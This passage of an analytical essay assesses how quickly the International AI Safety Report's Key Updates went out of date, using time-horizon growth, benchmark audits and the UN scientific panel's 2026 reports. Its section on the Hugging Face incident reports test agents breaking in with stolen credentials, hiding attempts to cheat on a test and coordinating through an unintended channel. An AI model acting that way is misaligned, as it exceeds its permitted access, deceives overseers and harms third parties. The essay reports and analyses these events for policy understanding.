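So even a complete search could plausibly find no citations if there had been ten useful readings. Finding none would be much less likely with a hundred, for which the same calculation gives a chance of less than 0.003%. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and if the true rate is lower, many more people could have found the updates useful without citing them.

Governments' use of the Report is even harder to trace because it is barred from making recommendations. A minister who adopts a proposal can name the committee that made it, but a review that only describes the evidence contains no proposals to adopt. The influence of the full editions is also hard to trace, although they had far more publicity, and their best-known effect on a government, in Canada, is uncertain. The lack of a decision traceable to the updates is therefore poor evidence that they helped governments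 less than a full edition did.

Panel members are best placed to know who received the updates and whether anyone used them, because their job includes spreading the findings. The organisers could ask each of them and publish the answers with the download figures.

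## How long the updates stayed current

Readers can use publication dates and later test results to check the organisers' claim that a yearly report falls behind, and to see how much the Key Updates helped. This evidence is good for test scores, which researchers can measure again, but weaker for judgments of risk, because experts disagree about what would prove such a judgment out of date.

### The gaps between publications

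The First Key Update came out 259 days after the first full edition. The Second Key Update followed 41 days later, and the second full edition came out 70 days after that. By 4 December 2026, another 304 days had passed.

How much a reader missed in each gap depends on how fast AI was changing, and time horizons offer a rough measure of that. If they double every $T$ months, then over a gap of $g$ months they grow by a factor of

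$$2^{g/T}.$$

Four and seven months are reasonable values for $T$. The 2026 edition mostly uses seven. The UN's scientific panel gave a range of four to seven months in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to the Hungarian news story *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (Infostart, 2026).

The first gap lasted about 8.5 months, so time horizons would have grown about 4.4-fold at the faster rate and 2.3-fold at the slower one. If the organisers had instead spaced the same two updates evenly between the full editions, around 1 June and in early October, each gap would have lasted about four months. Horizons would then have grown twofold at the faster rate and 1.5-fold at the slower one before the next publication. The table compares these schedules with two others.

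| Schedule between the two full editions | Longest gap | Growth in that gap, doubling every 4 months | Growth in that gap, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 370 days | 8.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Two updates, as published | 259 days | 4.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| One update, halfway | 185 days | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Two updates, evenly spaced | 123 days | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold |

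A single update in early August 2025 would have kept readers more current than the two published that autumn. The publication schedule only affects how the year's growth in time horizons is divided between the gaps, and more than half of the year's doublings came before the first update.

Readers following capabilities waited 259 days after the January 2025 report for the First Key Update, then 111 days for the 2026 edition. The Second Key Update did not shorten that wait, because it was about safeguards. Readers interested in safeguards waited 300 days after January 2025 for the Second Key Update, then ten weeks for the 2026 edition.

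The calculation is only a guide. Time horizons mostly describe software tasks, and a system that can handle tasks four times as long is not four times as dangerous. The doubling time is also uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean about 7.5-fold growth in the first gap.

### The age of the evidence on publication day

The gaps understate how far behind readers were, because each text was already old when it came out. Bengio and his team finished the first full edition 55 days before its publication. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, at least 64 days before the edition came out. The First Key Update has no stated cutoff, but the Humanity's Last Exam score it reports dates from August 2025, at least 45 days before the update appeared.

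On 14 October 2025, the day before the First Key Update, the January edition was the newest text available and its evidence was 313 days old. Horizons would have grown about sixfold by then at the faster rate and 2.8-fold at the slower one. On 4 December 2026, the newest evidence in the second full edition was just over a year old, and horizons would have grown about eightfold or 3.3-fold. That gap would have been the same if the organisers had published nothing between editions.

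The delay also shortens the time a figure is useful. If a policymaker can tolerate a time horizon that is wrong by a factor of two, the figure stays usable for one doubling time after the cutoff, which is four to seven months. The 2026 edition was published two months after its cutoff, so its figure would have gone out of date between early April and early July 2026. Two months of review and production would matter little in a slow-moving field, but here they took up as much as half of the figure's useful life, which is an argument for the lighter review that the Key Updates seem to have had.

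### Four figures after October 2025

The First Key Update put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 26%, a figure from Scale AI, which helped create the exam. On 18 November 2025, 34 days after the update appeared, Google announced Gemini 3 Pro and reported that it scored 37.5% without tools. Google tested its own model, but even with a generous allowance for that, the October figure was well out of date a week before the Second Key Update came out.

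Scores on FrontierMath, the benchmark of hard mathematical problems that the organisers used in their Transformer op-ed, changed much more. Both the op-ed and the 2026 edition put the best score at about 25%. In July 2026, the UN panel reported a rise from 19% to 88% within one year, according to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* by the patent attorney Phillips (2026). The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, but those errors could not plausibly account for most of the rise.

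On 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after the second full edition came out, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability and stopped relying on it. Its auditors had looked at 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, whose data the First Key Update used for its figure of over 60%, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

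The audit changes what the October figure meant. If 59.4% of 138 problems are faulty, that makes about 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, or 16%. A system that wrote perfect code and had memorised nothing might therefore score only about 84%. Measured against the sound problems alone, a score of 60% could be as high as

$$\frac{0.60}{0.84}\approx 0.71.$$

Faulty tests would have lowered the score and memorised answers would have raised it, but nobody knows which effect was larger. In October, Bengio and colleagues had warned about memorised problems but not about faulty tests.

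Estimates of a system's time horizon can change even when the system does not. The update put the longest 50% horizon at over two hours, which was almost certainly a measurement of GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. In January 2026, METR measured GPT-5 again with a revised set of tasks and got 214 minutes, or about three and a half hours. In March, it found that its modelling assumptions had raised the values for recent models by up to a fifth, so GPT-5's horizon could be a little under three hours. "Over two hours" was still true, but it probably understated what the best system of the time could do.

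Newer models soon exceeded that figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the same month as the second full edition. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Even compared with GPT-5's higher figure of 214 minutes, 16 hours is a 4.5-fold increase. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and METR evaluated the Mythos version in March 2026, so the horizon doubled about every three months, faster than either rate in the table.

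METR's May result of sixteen hours, or two working days, also casts doubt on a statement in the 2026 edition. In a table of what general-purpose AI cannot do, Bengio and colleagues list "independently executing multi-day projects" and say that most experts agree. The experts may still have been right about real projects, which involve other people and changing aims, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. But it was no longer clear that they were right about two-day software tasks.

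### Evidence that arrived between publications

Test scores arrive continuously, but some of the most important evidence of the period came as reports of single events or studies:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign that attackers had largely automated with its models.
- In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI systems had moved ahead of their earlier trend on its cyber tasks.
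- In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Readers waited less than three months for the 2026 edition's account of the espionage case. As of 4 December 2026, nothing in the series covers the other two cases.

The Hugging Face case would have been an obvious subject for a Key Update. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released, were taking an internal cyber security test called ExploitGym and used stolen or compromised credentials to get in. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents. Some agents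 hid their attempts to cheat on the test, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

### Which conclusions held

The Key Updates' figures went out of date faster than their conclusions. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that memorised questions could inflate test scores and that high scores did not guarantee good results at work. OpenAI's audit supported the first point, and the UN panel repeated it in July 2026, noting that AI systems can memorise published solutions to tests.

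The finding on jobs also held for at least eight months. The UN panel still could not say how AI would affect employment, or whether workers' productivity gains would lead to more economic growth. Both updates had also depended on companies for evidence about the gravest risks, and this problem persisted. Infostart reports that the panel found existing safety tools often rely on test data that companies publish themselves. Phillips summarises the panel as saying that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

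The conclusion on cyber attacks went out of date much sooner. The First Key Update said AI systems were significantly weak at carrying out whole attacks without human guidance, so it named people working with AI as the main near-term threat. Anthropic's report on a cyber attack campaign weakened that conclusion within a month, although people had still directed the campaign at critical points. No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

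The update had also cited research from an AI company, which found that models could not yet mislead their evaluators well enough to cause harm in deployment. The July agents harmed Hugging Face, but they did not strictly refute this finding because they were being tested rather than deployed.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control. Seven months later, as co-chair of the UN panel, Bengio appeared to contradict this by saying that the conditions for loss of control had all come together in a real system. This is partly because the two texts define the term differently. The edition defines loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the UN panel defines it as situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an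 autonomous system. People did stop the agents in July, so the incident falls short of the edition's definition but comes close to the panel's. An official who read both texts without comparing the definitions would conclude that the experts had reversed themselves.

Statements that AI cannot yet do something go out of date most easily, because one new model can disprove them. A statement that the evidence is weak stays true until researchers complete better studies, which takes a long time. The cyber finding and the two "cannot" statements in the 2026 edition are the kind that goes out of date easily, while the findings on jobs and on the reliability of tests are not.

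### The Report in 2026

The organisers appear to have published no Key Update in 2026 up to 4 December, and no known press report or government notice mentions a planned third edition. Australia's Department of Industry listed two updates on its Second Key Update page, which it revised in June 2026. The organisers issued press releases for both updates and the second edition, so a further update or plans for a third edition would probably have been reported, but a notice posted only on the Report's own website could have gone unreported.

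Both 2025 updates had come out by the 304th day after that year's full edition, but none had come out by the same point after the 2026 edition.

The organisers had not strictly promised any updates for 2026. In November 2025, Bengio said through PR Newswire that the aim was "to continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates" ahead of the second edition. His October foreword had set no such limit. At the summit in India, he pledged continued support for independent scientific assessments, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). That pledge did not commit the organisers to publishing more updates.

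Nobody has explained the pause, so the reasons given here are guesses. The simplest is that Bengio now also leads a body with a similar task, which may have left his team little time for updates while it planned a third edition. The governments may also have wanted to wait and see whether two scientific reviews of AI were necessary.

### The UN panel's reports and briefs

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, independently of any government, institution or company, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the Assembly had confirmed the members. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compared the panel's ambition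 to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a little over four months later. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights, and child safety. It returns to environmental harm, which both Key Updates omitted, and covers inequality between countries in more detail than the Report. For example, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Phillips cites an example from the panel's findings on language, in which machine translation from Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis".

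Some of the UN panel's numbers already improve on those in the February edition. Bengio and colleagues had estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. The UN panel counted over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, though the two counts may not cover the same products.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish much as the Report did in 2025, with a yearly report and shorter texts in between. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) says the panel will update it "progressively throughout the year" and write thematic briefs on developments "as they arise". The panel says its next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. According to the United Nations, the Dialogue has no power to regulate, so the panel's readers, like the Report's, may or may not act on what they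 read.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, is the nearest thing to a Key Update in 2026. The panel released it on 21 September, about ten weeks after the event. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that three conditions were present together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel attributes the immediate failure to neglected cyber security practices. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

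An event prompted this brief, whereas the Second Key Update seems to have followed a schedule. The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", so readers knew that its text was not final. Neither Key Update carried a comparable warning about its lighter review. There are signs of haste in the press release, though, where a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, includes a sentence followed immediately by a repeat of its first 24 words. Hindustan Times printed the repetition.

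The brief also got a quicker public response than either Key Update. Guterres issued a statement of support the same day and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute. That day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway also adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. They can hardly have drafted it in the few hours after the brief came out, so the brief probably benefited from the timing more than it influenced the governments.

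Outside experts criticised the brief, but none are known to have criticised the Key Updates. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case, its framing, its proposed solution and its own opacity. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of model alignment, and so made a company's misbehaviour look like a technical mystery. This is a little unfair, because the brief does name poor cyber security as the immediate lesson. But the panel's members call that the "default interpretation" and direct their larger warning at training methods, so Tucker and colleagues are right about the emphasis.

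The emphasis matters because researchers disagree about it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The Report's rules would have required the writers to present both sides of such a disagreement. The panel has a similar duty to document disagreements, and a longer review might have given LeCun's view more room.

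### Faster sources of evidence

In the autumn of 2026, governments and scientists proposed ways to collect evidence sooner. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body that would keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. On 9 November, seven AI companies and several governments backed a French appeal to put developers' non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to make their assessments comparable and to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

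If any of these proposals is carried out, it would change what a Key Update has to do. Much of the First Key Update consisted of collected scores and company announcements, which a public directory could supply within days. Officials would still need someone to judge which results were comparable, as the histories of SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks show. For now, two private research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, do most of the continuous tracking.

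### Whether slow synthesis is good enough

The argument for a slower report is that officials in most countries need a reliable explanation more than the latest score. The UN panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. In Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered the presentation of the 2026 edition at Daystar University as current news. The article gives figures on fake images and cloned voices, along with the edition's finding that people who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their own skills. This information depends little on which model was leading that month. The article also repeats the figure of 700 million weekly users, which is too low by now but still gives a fair idea of the scale of adoption.

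Laws take years to write, so legislators need claims that will still be true when a law takes effect. The Key Updates' conclusions about unreliable tests, voluntary commitments and layered safeguards are durable enough for that purpose. A slower process also gives experts time to dispute an interpretation before publication, and the brief on Hugging Face shows what can happen when they don't have that time.

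The counterargument is that some decisions cannot wait for a settled interpretation. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* reported that the UN panel had also warned of this evidence dilemma. The February edition would have been little help to a ministry deciding in the summer of 2026 whether to give AI agents access to its networks. Its newest evidence predated Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, and its table of limitations would have encouraged the ministry to rely on agents being unable to work alone for long.

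The argument against a yearly text is stronger for cyber security and autonomous agents, where several statements no longer held within nine months and a mistake could do damage quickly. For jobs, adoption and the state of company safeguards, a yearly text was current enough. The organisers could therefore have revised two or three sections of the 2026 edition in July or August and left the rest alone. They had taken this selective approach in the First Key Update, but by December 2026 they had not used it again. The 2026 edition gives its evidence cutoff only in the introduction, several pages after the summary that most officials would read, so a reader who opened it that month could easily mistake year-old findings for current ones.
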